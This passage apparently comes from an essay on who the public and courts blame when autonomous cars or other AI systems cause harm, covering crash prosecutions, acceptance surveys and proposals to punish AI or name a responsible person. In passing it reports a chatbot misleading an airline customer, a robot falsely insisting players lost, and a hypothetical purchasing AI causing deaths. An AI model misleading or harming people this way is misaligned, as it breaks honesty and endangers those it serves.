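Prosecutors treated the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, much as Awad's participants judged cases of shared driving. Both the car and its safety driver had failed to prevent the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

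The case thus produced someone to punish, but the punishment came more than five years after the crash and did not include prison. In the meantime, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with the crash. Feier and colleagues suggest that these attacks may reflect a retribution gap. The attacks happened before prosecutors had charged anyone, so the attackers may have been frustrated by the lack of a culprit. But they may also have been afraid of the cars, or angry that companies were testing them on public streets.

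In July 2026, Texas prosecutors charged a 44-year-old man with manslaughter after his Tesla crashed into a house in suburban Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car's automated driving assistance system was operating, according to court papers described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The driver had blamed Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Who Blamed FSD For Fatal Home Crash Charged With Manslaughter* (2026). Tesla requires the driver to supervise the software despite its name.

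*Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, 2026) reports that the American road safety regulator is also investigating the crash. The death has therefore led to both a criminal case against the driver and a safety investigation that could result in changes to the car. The charge alone doesn't establish that the driver was at fault, and a jury might accept that the software was to blame.

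Prosecutions may not reflect whom the public blames. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, which is usually easier against one driver who looked away than against a company where hundreds of people worked on the software. The public could blame Uber or Tesla more than the driver even when only the driver is prosecuted.

The 2016 Tesla crash, in which the car hit a truck, is better evidence about the public because the driver died and could not face trial. Awad and colleagues describe how press coverage focused on the driver's mistakes. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. His family said they did not blame the car. Like the participants in Awad's experiments, the press paid more attention to human mistakes than to the machine's, even though neither the driver nor the car had braked.

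### When there is no human driver

Prosecutors in Arizona and Texas charged the person behind the wheel, but a robotaxi has no such person. The best evidence on who is blamed then comes from McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024). *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by automated cars and robot soldiers. People blamed human drivers more than users of automated cars, and blamed soldiers who caused the harm themselves more than those who had handed their duties to robots. As the humans became less involved, people put more blame on the manufacturers and the technology company's executives.

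McManus and colleagues found this both when people rated each party's blame separately and when they divided a fixed total of blame. The separate ratings matter because dividing a fixed total forces people to blame someone else more whenever they blame the driver less.

People may even blame the passengers. In Awad's experiment, the person in a fully automated car got an average rating of 33 out of 100 for a death they could not have prevented. The car or its manufacturer got a similar rating, 36, when a human crashed an ordinary car. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think passengers accept some responsibility just by getting in. If so, a passenger in a fatal robotaxi crash could face public anger, though a criminal charge is unlikely.

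These results fit poorly with the unmet-demand account. They suggest that people would blame the manufacturer and its executives for the 50 deaths caused by the automated system in the example, and would blame the car or its manufacturer about as much as they would blame a human driver who made the same mistake.

But the unmet-demand account may still be right, because blame need not lead to a wish for punishment. Awad and colleagues point out that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish anyone. Their blame ratings also combine the car with its manufacturer, and they did not ask what should happen to either.

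It also matters whether people believe the company took reasonable care. Danaher's retribution gap arises only if the company took such care, but Awad and colleagues did not tell participants how careful the manufacturer had been. Someone who reads that a car failed to avoid a pedestrian may assume an engineer did a bad job or an executive rushed the car onto the road. Researchers could test this by describing the same fatal crash to everyone but telling only half of them that independent inspectors had found the company's testing thorough. If this half still wanted to punish the company, their desire for retribution would have a target even where Danaher thinks nobody deserves punishment. If they stopped blaming the company but remained angry, that would support the unmet-demand account.

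A company might also protect itself from blame by having a human supervise its cars remotely, even if this does little for safety. Suppose a robotaxi company pays an employee to watch 20 cars from an office, with a button that can stop any of them. After a fatal crash, the company's records show that the employee had two seconds to press the button. Awad's results suggest that people would blame the employee heavily, and blame the company less than if nobody had been supervising the car, even though two seconds may be too short for anyone watching 20 cars to react.

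## Whether people reject a safer system because nobody can be punished

Someone who blames the manufacturer for a robotaxi death may still want robotaxis on the road. In most experiments on blame, researchers don't ask participants whether they would allow or use the machine. Other researchers have measured acceptance directly by asking people how safe a machine must be, and have tested several explanations for their answers.

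### How safe people want cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, measured indirectly how much safer than human drivers people want self-driving cars to be, because few people have a considered view on the question. They surveyed 499 people in China. Some read about traffic with human drivers, and others about a future with self-driving cars. Everyone then rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". More people accepted a risk when deaths were rarer. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. By this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

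In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Peng Liu warned that a single survey was not conclusive. Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* and got similar results. The table shows how many times safer, on average, a self-driving car had to be for people to accept it as readily as a human driver.

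| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

In the example with 100 deaths, these ratios would require the automated system to cause at most about 18 to 21 deaths a year. A system that caused 50 would fall far short. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would meet the requirement for injuries in both countries, but nobody yet knows whether they would meet the one for deaths.

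But participants also rejected the traffic risk they already live with. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the real figure was 8.5. In China, the real figure was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. People in both countries still drive because they need to get to work. Their answers therefore describe the risk they would like, and they may tolerate much more from a useful machine.

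In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked half of a representative sample of 1,745 Americans to imagine that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half to imagine that the companies published safety figures for each human driver. Participants then used a slider to show what share of the average driver's accidents the car or driver would have to avoid before they would ride with it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of accidents. Fewer people were willing to ride in a self-driving car than with a human driver when both avoided 75% or 90% of accidents.

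In a later experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues measured safety by rank among drivers instead of by number of accidents. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. The 11-point difference is the extra safety people wanted from a machine for all reasons combined. If some of it comes from having no driver to punish, that part is probably smaller than 11 points, unless people also have reasons to prefer machines.

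### Error rates in medicine

People also set a stricter standard for medical AI, even when hardly anyone would want to punish a mistake. A hospital in Copenhagen began using a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, and the program graded the first patient wrongly. The radiology department then asked its staff, from radiologists to secretaries, how often it would be acceptable for humans and AI to make mistakes at this task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that 44 of them on average accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

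The program had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, and human readers had rates of 10% to 14%. The staff were therefore asking for a program twice as accurate as theirs, while roughly accepting their colleagues' performance. This was an informal poll at one hospital, and the staff had just seen the program fail. Still, misreading a knee image doesn't kill anyone, and it would be odd to want a radiographer to suffer for it. People can evidently hold machines to a higher standard for reasons other than a frustrated wish to punish someone.

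In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), about 64% of doctors from several specialities wanted a program that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of a program that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. They were stricter when a specialist remained in charge. If they were worried about having nobody to hold responsible, we would expect them to be stricter about screening, where a program is more likely to work alone. They were probably stricter about diagnosis because a specialist gains little from the advice of a program that is less accurate than they are.

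*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) describes interviews with women in Sweden, who were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. They felt that it is human to make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to work without errors and saw no point in introducing it otherwise. Two added that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, whereas a fault in a program could affect every patient.

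The unmet-demand account is right only if people excuse human mistakes but not the same mistakes by machines. These women did, but their reasons were about what the technology is for and how widely it could fail. They did not complain that a program, unlike a doctor, cannot lose a medical licence.

The strictest demands may come partly from not knowing how common errors are. In a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021), respondents underestimated the error rates of algorithms that assess borrowers and predict reoffending, and accepted even fewer errors than they had estimated. People who think current systems are nearly perfect will find a realistic error rate unacceptable.

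Patients seem less demanding when they compare complete options. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), people with a disease that damages central vision ranked ways of deciding whether to treat them again. They cared most about the error rate and about having the result checked. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all whether the checker was human. Patients who wanted a person to answer for a wrong decision should have preferred a human checker. Several patients did write that hospitals should not use AI at all, so the comments were more hostile to AI than the rankings were.

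### Why people want so much extra safety

Overconfidence is one of the causes Shariff and colleagues measured. They asked participants what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. In the example, a driver who believes this expects a region full of drivers like them to have about 34 deaths a year. The automated system, with 50 deaths, looks more dangerous to them than their own driving, so they can refuse it without considering whether anyone could be punished. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader, Bonnefon points out that if only 2% of drivers thought they were below average, only 2% would want a car slightly better than average.

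People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from self-driving cars, and this rating predicted their answers better than age or gender did. In the experiment with 1,925 people, the researchers therefore tried to reduce overconfidence. Half of the participants first read that most people wrongly think they are better than average, including at driving. They then rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other half. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

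Overconfidence may therefore not be why people hold machines to such a high standard. The earlier correlation could have another explanation, such as some participants tending to push every slider far to the right.

Shariff and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference between machines and humans to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. This term mostly names the pattern without explaining why people are reluctant. Liu and colleagues tried to find out why by telling 292 students at a Chinese university that they were about to take a taxi. Some were told that a human would drive and others that the car would drive itself, but in both cases the driving would be exactly as safe as the average human driver's. The students rated their fear, their trust in the driving and how acceptable they found the risk.

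They found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and lower trust explained this better than fear did. In a further study, trust and fear both helped explain why people were less willing to ride in one. This supports the other-causes account, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone could be punished after a crash. Some people might distrust a self-driving car because nobody would go to prison if it killed them. Having nobody to punish would then reduce acceptance by lowering trust, but the survey would show only the lower trust and not the reason for it.

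People may also feel betrayed by a machine that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, nearly doubling their total risk to avoid a small chance of betrayal.

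Carmakers have promised that self-driving cars will prevent up to 94% of road deaths, so a death caused by one could feel like a betrayal. That feeling would make people both angrier and less willing to ride. So even if the people most eager to punish were also the most hostile to robotaxis, this would not show that they opposed the cars because there was nobody to punish.

In a 2017 poll cited by Shariff and colleagues, the most common reasons Americans gave for not wanting to ride in a self-driving car were lack of trust (42%) and safety (30%). Only 9% gave enjoyment of driving as a reason. Crockett's experiment showed that such answers can't rule out a retributive motive.

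### When benefits and control decide

Some researchers doubt that people have any general aversion to algorithms. In research at Radboud University, more than 1,000 people answered questions about dating and investing, and were much more likely to choose an algorithm when they learned it had a better chance of success. Gabi Schaap, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) that previous studies had often failed to offer a fair choice. They might, for example, compare a doctor with human empathy to a robot that is good at mathematics.

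*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) described a human expert and an algorithm in the same terms. In the first of three experiments, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their income with the help of one or the other. Each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and each either gave advice or made the investment without asking. Participants marked their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

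The average was 3.75, close enough to the midpoint of 4 that the difference could be due to chance. When the algorithm offered the higher return and the expert the lower one, the average rose to 6.2. Having the final say had a much smaller effect, and no detectable effect when the researchers repeated the experiment with £1 of real money.

Control mattered more in the third experiment, in which the expert or the algorithm chose a romantic partner. People cared more about having the final say than about whether the match was 75% or 95% accurate, and they slightly preferred the human expert overall. A robotaxi passenger gives up nearly all control, but it is hard to guess whether people would treat a taxi ride more like choosing an investment or choosing a partner.

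These results suggest that people will choose a machine if they can see that it does the job better, and that they may want a say in some decisions. But the harms in these experiments, such as a bad investment or a dull evening, are not fatal and fall on the person who chose the algorithm. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi never agreed to the risk. We would expect the wish to punish to be strongest in such cases, which the experiments did not test.

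### Who has to answer for a crash

Judges seem to treat self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) described the same accident to trial judges, varying only whether a self-driving car or a human driver caused it. The judges assigned more liability when the car had driven itself, and considered the same injuries more serious. Rachlinski and Wistrich fear that judges will impose more liability on the makers and users of self-driving cars than on those of conventional cars. As the displaced-blame account predicts, the added liability would make safer cars more expensive and slow their adoption, whatever the public thought of them.

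Having someone to hold liable can also put customers off if they are the ones who would have to pay. *Survey*, an article in the motor-trade magazine The Shop, reports that 35% of people in a consumer survey said they would not buy a car with self-driving features if the driver were liable for crashes. Another 20% said it would make no difference. Among all respondents, 49% said such a rule would make them more stressed when using the features, and 13% said it would make them less stressed. The survey asked about liability rather than punishment, but the threat of prison would probably be at least as unwelcome.

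A death might be easier to accept when there is nobody to blame. In *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop, study or regulate self-driving cars. Participant 45 said that people look for someone to blame "nine times out of 10", but thought that some might prefer a death caused by a machine "because there isn't a face to blame". A family that loses someone to lightning grieves, but unlike a family that loses someone to a drunk driver, it has no trial to attend and nobody to hate for years afterwards.

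Milford and colleagues call this an open question, and one expert's hunch is weak evidence of how bereaved families would react. Many of the other experts would also have disagreed that there was no person behind the car's decisions. Sixteen said that a car's decisions come from outside it, and several of these named the people who design it. Another expert saw something like intent in a car's response because engineers had prepared it in advance. If the public agrees, a death caused by a machine will seem less like a natural accident and more like the result of a human decision.

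Still, the hunch is the opposite of the unmet-demand account, and the studies described here can't show which is right. They vary who is driving, how safe the car is, how much control people have, or how confident they are in themselves. None varies whether anyone can be punished while keeping everything else the same. The most important step in the unmet-demand account, from dissatisfaction to lower acceptance, therefore remains untested.

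### An experiment that could settle it

The test would extend the comparison between two equally safe systems, only one of which has an executive who can go to prison. Participants would read that their region has 100 road deaths a year and is considering an automated system that would cause 80, 50 or 20. They would also read one of five accounts of what happens after a death.

| Who can be punished | What participants read |
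|---|---|
| A supervisor | The employee who was monitoring the car can go to prison |
| The company | A court can take a year's profits |
| A named executive | The executive who approved the system can go to prison |
| The AI system | A court can order its permanent deletion |
| Nobody | The law imposes no penalty on anyone |

The supervisor has to be an employee, because participants who imagined themselves at risk of prison would have a selfish reason to refuse. In all five versions, the company compensates the family and corrects the fault, so that nobody rejects the system out of sympathy for unpaid victims.

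Deterrence is difficult to exclude, since the threat of prison could lead people to expect safer cars. Participants should read that independent inspectors have certified how many deaths there will be over the next ten years, whatever the courts do. Some won't believe it, so the researchers should ask everyone how many deaths they actually expect, and check whether people in the executive version expect fewer. A stricter version could borrow from Baron and Ritov, who described a company that was about to close. In this version, the executive would have retired and another firm would run the cars, so prison couldn't make that executive more careful.

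Participants also need to know whether the company took reasonable care. If it was careless and the law still punishes nobody, they may be angry about impunity, which has little to do with AI. Danaher's retribution gap concerns the careful company, so half of the participants should read that inspectors found its testing thorough. Those participants may think it unjust to send the executive to prison, and find the system less acceptable as a result. That would mean that punishing someone who is not at fault does not make people more willing to accept the system.

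A few participants should read about a taxi service whose human drivers cause the same number of deaths but are legally exempt from punishment. If people reject this service just as firmly, they dislike impunity in general, not just for machines.

Each participant would then say whether they would vote to allow the system and whether they would ride in it. The two answers can differ, since somebody may ride in a car every day and still want its maker taken to court. The researchers could also ask both questions again after changing who can be punished. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) sets out a similar procedure in which mock jurors divide the fault for harm by generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself, then do so again after learning the legal rules that determine who pays. That experiment concerns fault and not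 acceptance, but asking the same person twice would show directly whether people change their answers when there is no longer anyone to punish. However, participants may guess what the researchers are looking for.

### How much extra safety a missing culprit costs

The results would make it possible to express the effect of a missing culprit as an amount of safety. Suppose that acceptance follows a simple formula:

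A = a + bR − cN

In the equation A = a + bR − cN, A is the percentage of people who accept the system, and R is the percentage by which it reduces deaths. N is 1 if nobody can be punished and 0 if the executive can. The constant a is the acceptance of a system that is no safer than humans and has a punishable executive, b is the acceptance gained for each percentage point of R, and c is the acceptance lost when nobody can be punished.

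If the executive is no longer punishable, acceptance falls by c. Each extra point of safety wins back b, so the system needs c/b more points of harm reduction to be as acceptable as before. Here are some invented results:

| Deaths a year with the system | Acceptance if an executive can be punished | Acceptance if nobody can be punished |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32% | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 44% |
| 20 | 68% | 62% |

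Acceptance rises by 18 points for every 30 fewer deaths a year, or 0.6 points per death (b). It is 6 points lower when nobody can be punished (c, from the last column), so such a system would have to cause 6/0.6, or 10, fewer deaths a year to be equally accepted. Half the public accepts a system with a punishable executive at 50 deaths a year, but accepts one with nobody to punish only at 40.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two versions, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per version, or 5,500 for all five. That survey would be large but affordable, and not much bigger than the three studies by Shariff and colleagues combined. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

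The unmet-demand account predicts that c is well above zero when we compare the version with nobody to punish with the executive version. If punishing the AI system satisfies people, acceptance in the AI-system version should be close to acceptance in the executive version. If Eng and Yam are right that punishing machines is less satisfying, it should be somewhat lower. The displaced-blame and other-causes accounts both predict that c is close to zero. If Participant 45 is right, c is negative, and people require less safety from a system with nobody to punish than from one with a culprit.

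The formula is only a rough guide, because acceptance is unlikely to rise in a straight line as safety improves. Some people may refuse any machine that kills anyone, and others may accept anything better than a human. The ratio also becomes unreliable when b is small. If safety hardly affected acceptance, dividing by b would produce an enormous number that reflected people's indifference to safety more than their views on punishment. Safety gains also have a limit, because deaths can't fall below zero. If half of the public would accept a system with a punishable executive only if it caused no more than 5 deaths a year, no further improvement could make up for a 10-point loss in acceptance.

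### The cost of waiting

Suppose voters in the region insist on a system that causes no more than 20 deaths a year, which is close to the threshold for deaths that Liu and colleagues found. Human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and the available system would cause 50, so holding it back leads to 50 additional deaths a year. If engineers need four years to improve the system, the delay causes 200 additional deaths.

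The lack of anyone to punish would explain only part of this. With the invented figures above, it tightens the threshold by 10 points, from 50 deaths to 40. But even a small change can delay a system that then falls just short of the threshold. A region that waits a year loses the same 50 lives whether the system needs to improve by 10 points or 30.

In a 2017 RAND report cited by Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves estimated that the United States would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years by allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver than by waiting until they are nearly perfect. Part of the gain comes from the data that cars collect on the road, which engineers need to improve them.

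Waiting could still save lives if releasing an imperfect system caused a backlash. Shariff and colleagues worry that many early crashes would create a reluctance that is hard to overcome later. In the example, the improved system would save 80 lives a year. If early deaths turned the public against automation and kept this system off the roads for two and a half years, 200 lives would be lost, as many as four years of early use had saved. With a longer ban, the early release would lead to more deaths than it prevented. So a regulator who cares only about saving lives has a reason to study public anger, even if they think it is unreasonable.

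### What people have done so far

In October 2025 the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a Waymo robotaxi if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," Mawakana replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Mawakana added that the challenge was to hold companies to a high enough standard of safety. Waymo staff assume that a fatal crash involving one of the company's cars will happen, and they plan for it.

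Any robotaxi executive would probably make that prediction in public, and some evidence counts against it. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the Uber crash in Arizona and a fatal Tesla crash. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much attention as the one in Arizona. But the poll measured fear, and people had good reason to fear a car whose software had failed to recognise a pedestrian. They could also blame the safety driver from the first week, so the lack of anyone to punish probably doesn't explain the rise.

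The fatal crashes involving Waymos are a poor test of the prediction that people will reject a safer system because nobody can be punished, since other road users had usually made the mistake. The two deaths in Waymo's first 127 million miles did not stop the company from expanding, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than twice that distance. Passengers are willing to use a car with no driver to punish, at least when it has not obviously killed anyone through its own error. But passengers are also the people who like robotaxis best, and people who refuse to ride in one can still vote to ban them.

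Passengers may also think that someone can be held responsible for a crash. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 newsletter article, credits Waymo with accepting liability in advance for how its cars drive. It contrasts this with Tesla, which a Florida jury ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages. If the public sees the company as a fitting target for punishment, the growth of robotaxis shows that people accept machines whose maker can be punished, but not whether they would accept machines when nobody can be.

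A better test may come when a robotaxi clearly causes a death and prosecutors announce months later that they will charge nobody. The announcement would add little information about how safely the cars drive, but it would end hope of a conviction. If the unmet-demand account is right, bookings and support in polls should fall again after the announcement. Researchers could look for the same pattern in the Uber case, where prosecutors cleared the company in 2019 and charged the safety driver in 2020. The evidence would be imperfect, because some people would take the decision not to prosecute as a sign that the company had been careful, and would trust it more.

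## Punishing the AI system or a person named in advance

If having nobody to punish does turn people against safer machines, the law could let courts punish the AI system itself or decide in advance which person will answer for it. Either way, the public would have to see the target as deserving punishment, the penalty would have to leave people feeling that justice has been done, and the threat of it would have to keep makers careful without keeping safer products off the market.

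### Human penalties translated for machines

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known advocate of putting machines on trial, proposed three models of criminal liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Giannini explains them in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In the first, a person uses the system as a tool to commit a crime, so that person is guilty. In the second, a programmer plans one crime and the system commits a different one, for which the programmer may also be liable. In the third, the system itself is guilty. Only the third could apply to a robotaxi whose makers planned no crime and took reasonable care.

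A crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and Hallevy thinks a machine can have the legal equivalent. A court would find a system negligent if it was unaware of a fact that it was capable of becoming aware of and that a reasonable person would have been aware of. A robotaxi that failed to detect a pedestrian in plain view would probably meet this test, so it could be guilty of negligent homicide even if nobody at the company had been negligent.

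To choose a sentence for a robot, Hallevy asks what a human penalty takes away and looks for an equivalent. Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* reproduces part of a Washington Post interview with Hallevy. Prison takes away freedom, which Hallevy treats as a robot's freedom to do its daily tasks, so the equivalent is a ban on those tasks. The equivalent of the death penalty is a shutdown. Hallevy expects community service to work better than a ban, and suggests that a convicted household robot could spend a few months cleaning the streets or helping in a library.

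These penalties make little sense for a robotaxi fleet. If a court ordered the cars to drive hospital patients for free, the program would do the same work as before and the company would lose the fares. A ban would be much worse because it would bring back human drivers. In the example with 100 deaths, banning the automated system for six months, as the equivalent of a prison sentence, would lead to about 25 more deaths.

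According to Giannini, Hallevy considers retribution and deterrence useless against machines, though they may be valuable against any humans who took part in the crime. That leaves reforming machines through further training and shutting down those that training cannot correct, much as engineers would do without a trial. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), Hallevy accepts that perhaps machines should not be criminally liable, but thinks their liability is an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law.

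### What victims may need to see

In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) imagines a society in which a charity quickly pays all the costs of anyone hit by a car. The driver walks away and may never think about the victim again. The victim has lost no money but may still feel a nagging frustration. Mulligan thinks the victim lacks satisfaction, which comes from restoring the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Making the wrongdoer suffer can restore that standing, but so can a sincere apology, a public judgment or a symbolic award of one dollar.

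Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns from experience. One robot starts breaking windows, while the others of the same model keep pruning bushes. Its programmers were careful and can't explain what went wrong. Mulligan argues that the robot itself is the cause of the damage, and that being angry with it is as rational as being angry with a dog for biting the postman. She thinks we can punish the robot without first deciding whether it is morally guilty. If it is as blameworthy as a human, it deserves a penalty. If it is more like a rock, the idea of deserving doesn't apply to it, so its moral status gives us no reason to spare it.

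A court could take the robot from its owner, as courts sometimes do with dangerous dogs, or order someone to erase its memory. But Mulligan suspects that victims would get the most satisfaction from an early medieval custom in which the authorities gave the victim's family the animal or object that had killed their relative. The family could keep the robot or smash it with a baseball bat. She wants the process to be official and public because a robot can't acknowledge that it did wrong in a way that people would appreciate. A judge's condemnation might partly make up for this, although Gollwitzer's experiments on revenge suggest that people want the offender to understand.

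People have often held ceremonies to punish animals and things. Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, recounts how the Persian king Xerxes ordered his men to whip the sea after a storm destroyed his bridge, and how a French judge sentenced a pig to hang in 1494 for killing a baby. But we don't know whether these punishments made anyone feel better.

Mulligan's argument works best when only one machine has gone wrong. Robotaxis in a fleet usually run the same software, so any of the others would probably have made the same mistake in the same place. Mulligan accepts that when many similar devices make the same error, people may blame the developer or manufacturer instead. A family that smashed the robotaxi that killed their relative would know that the same software was still driving the rest of the fleet.

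### Robots that learn from blame

In The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley defends punishing robots, in reply to Sparrow's argument about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Cogley argues that a robot can work well among people only if it learns from their criticism. He concludes that engineers should give it "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, records how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot less likely to do it again. The robot need not feel anything. Cogley thinks that such a robot would deserve blame because it could respond as a human does, by acknowledging that it had acted wrongly and changing its behaviour.

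Sparrow argued that a machine can't be a fitting target for punishment unless its suffering would move us. Cogley replies that we usually justify punishing people by its good effects, such as deterring others, restoring trust, condemning the act or teaching the offender. He thinks it would be even better if we could get these effects from a robot without causing pain. He accepts that this may not be punishment in the strict sense, which requires harm. But if people object simply because they enjoy hurting wrongdoers, Cogley thinks we should question that desire rather than treat it as a reason against using robots.

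This is a good answer to Sparrow's moral argument, but telling people that their wish to see someone suffer is sadistic will not satisfy it. Cogley does expect people to see robots as deserving, and cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that participants had lost a game. 65% of participants held the robot at least partly accountable, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. But cheating someone in a game is very different from killing a pedestrian, and the participants could argue with Robovie face to face, which a robotaxi's passengers and victims can't do with its software.

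### Deleting a program that has many copies

Ordering a machine's destruction is simple when there is only one of it. Ungless and colleagues ask who the accused would be if an AI system were spread over many places or existed in several versions. Imagine that 5,000 robotaxis run the same version of a driving program and one of them kills a pedestrian. A court that wanted to delete the program would have three options:

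- It could delete only the copy in the car that hit the pedestrian. The company could reinstall the same program the next day.
- It could delete that version from every car immediately. If the company had no replacement ready, human drivers would return. In the example with 100 deaths, about four more people would die for every month without the system.
- It could wait until engineers had corrected the fault, then delete the old version. Nobody would die because of the delay, but the company would have replaced the old version anyway.

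The safest option is therefore also the one that punishes least. A court could make the sentence harsher by ordering the company to destroy its training data, so it could not build a nearly identical program. But the data may include what engineers have learned from past crashes, and destroying it could make the next version more dangerous. Deletion could also destroy evidence the family needs to find out why their relative died. If investigators kept a copy for this purpose, some people might feel that the program had escaped its sentence.

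The court would also have to give its order to the company rather than the program. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, point out that courts normally control people and companies by threatening to punish them for disobedience, and that ordering a robot not to do something is often difficult. In practice, a judge would order engineers to delete the program and threaten to punish them or their employer if they refused.

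### Companies that hide behind a machine

Before a court can convict a program, the law has to make it a legal person, something that can have legal rights or duties of its own, as a company can. In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots as one way to handle liability for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots was inappropriate in any form.

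Abbott and Sarch (2019) discuss this dispute in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* and point out that the law could give an AI system duties without rights, so that it could face trial but not vote or own property. They still worry that it would gradually acquire rights, as American companies have. They also fear that people would expect too much of a machine the state treated like a member of society, which could be dangerous if people relied on it.

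Even if these fears are unfounded, companies could pass responsibility to a machine whose punishment would achieve nothing. Ungless and colleagues attribute this objection to Joanna Bryson and colleagues. For example, a robotaxi company could let a court convict and delete its program while the managers who had rushed it onto the road kept their jobs and bonuses.

Companies already have a reason to shift blame to their AI systems. Air Canada denied responsibility for a chatbot that had misled a customer, but lost the case because it was as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the airline would at least have had a better argument.

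The more such a punishment satisfied the public, the more useful it would be to a careless company, because people who felt that the machine had got what it deserved might stop asking what the managers had done. According to Giannini, the legal scholar Ying Hu thinks instead that putting a robot on trial would help to identify the humans at fault, because innocent employees would be more willing to cooperate with investigators. This could be true of an employee who feared being blamed personally, but managers would have little reason to help if convicting the robot ended the matter.

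### A responsible person for every system

Under a rule in the Book of Exodus, which Wilson quotes, an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned, but its owner goes free. If the owner knew that the ox was in the habit of goring and failed to keep it in, the owner must die too. Abbott and Sarch similarly want to punish people for their own carelessness with AI, but not the AI itself.

They imagine an AI system that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material, has it delivered to student housing, and causes several deaths. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care, so prosecutors can't charge anyone under existing criminal law. Something partly similar happened in 2015, when Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin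 online each week and had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that in such cases the law should designate a "responsible person" for the AI system rather than punish the system itself. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer. They prefer this fixed order to a public register of names, which might have to cover every AI system because even a simple program can cause unforeseeable harm.

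The responsible person could be a company or one of its executives. It could not be a junior employee, because the company could use that employee as a "fall guy". This would protect people like the Uber safety driver from becoming the only available target. Suppliers also could not pass the role on to consumers.

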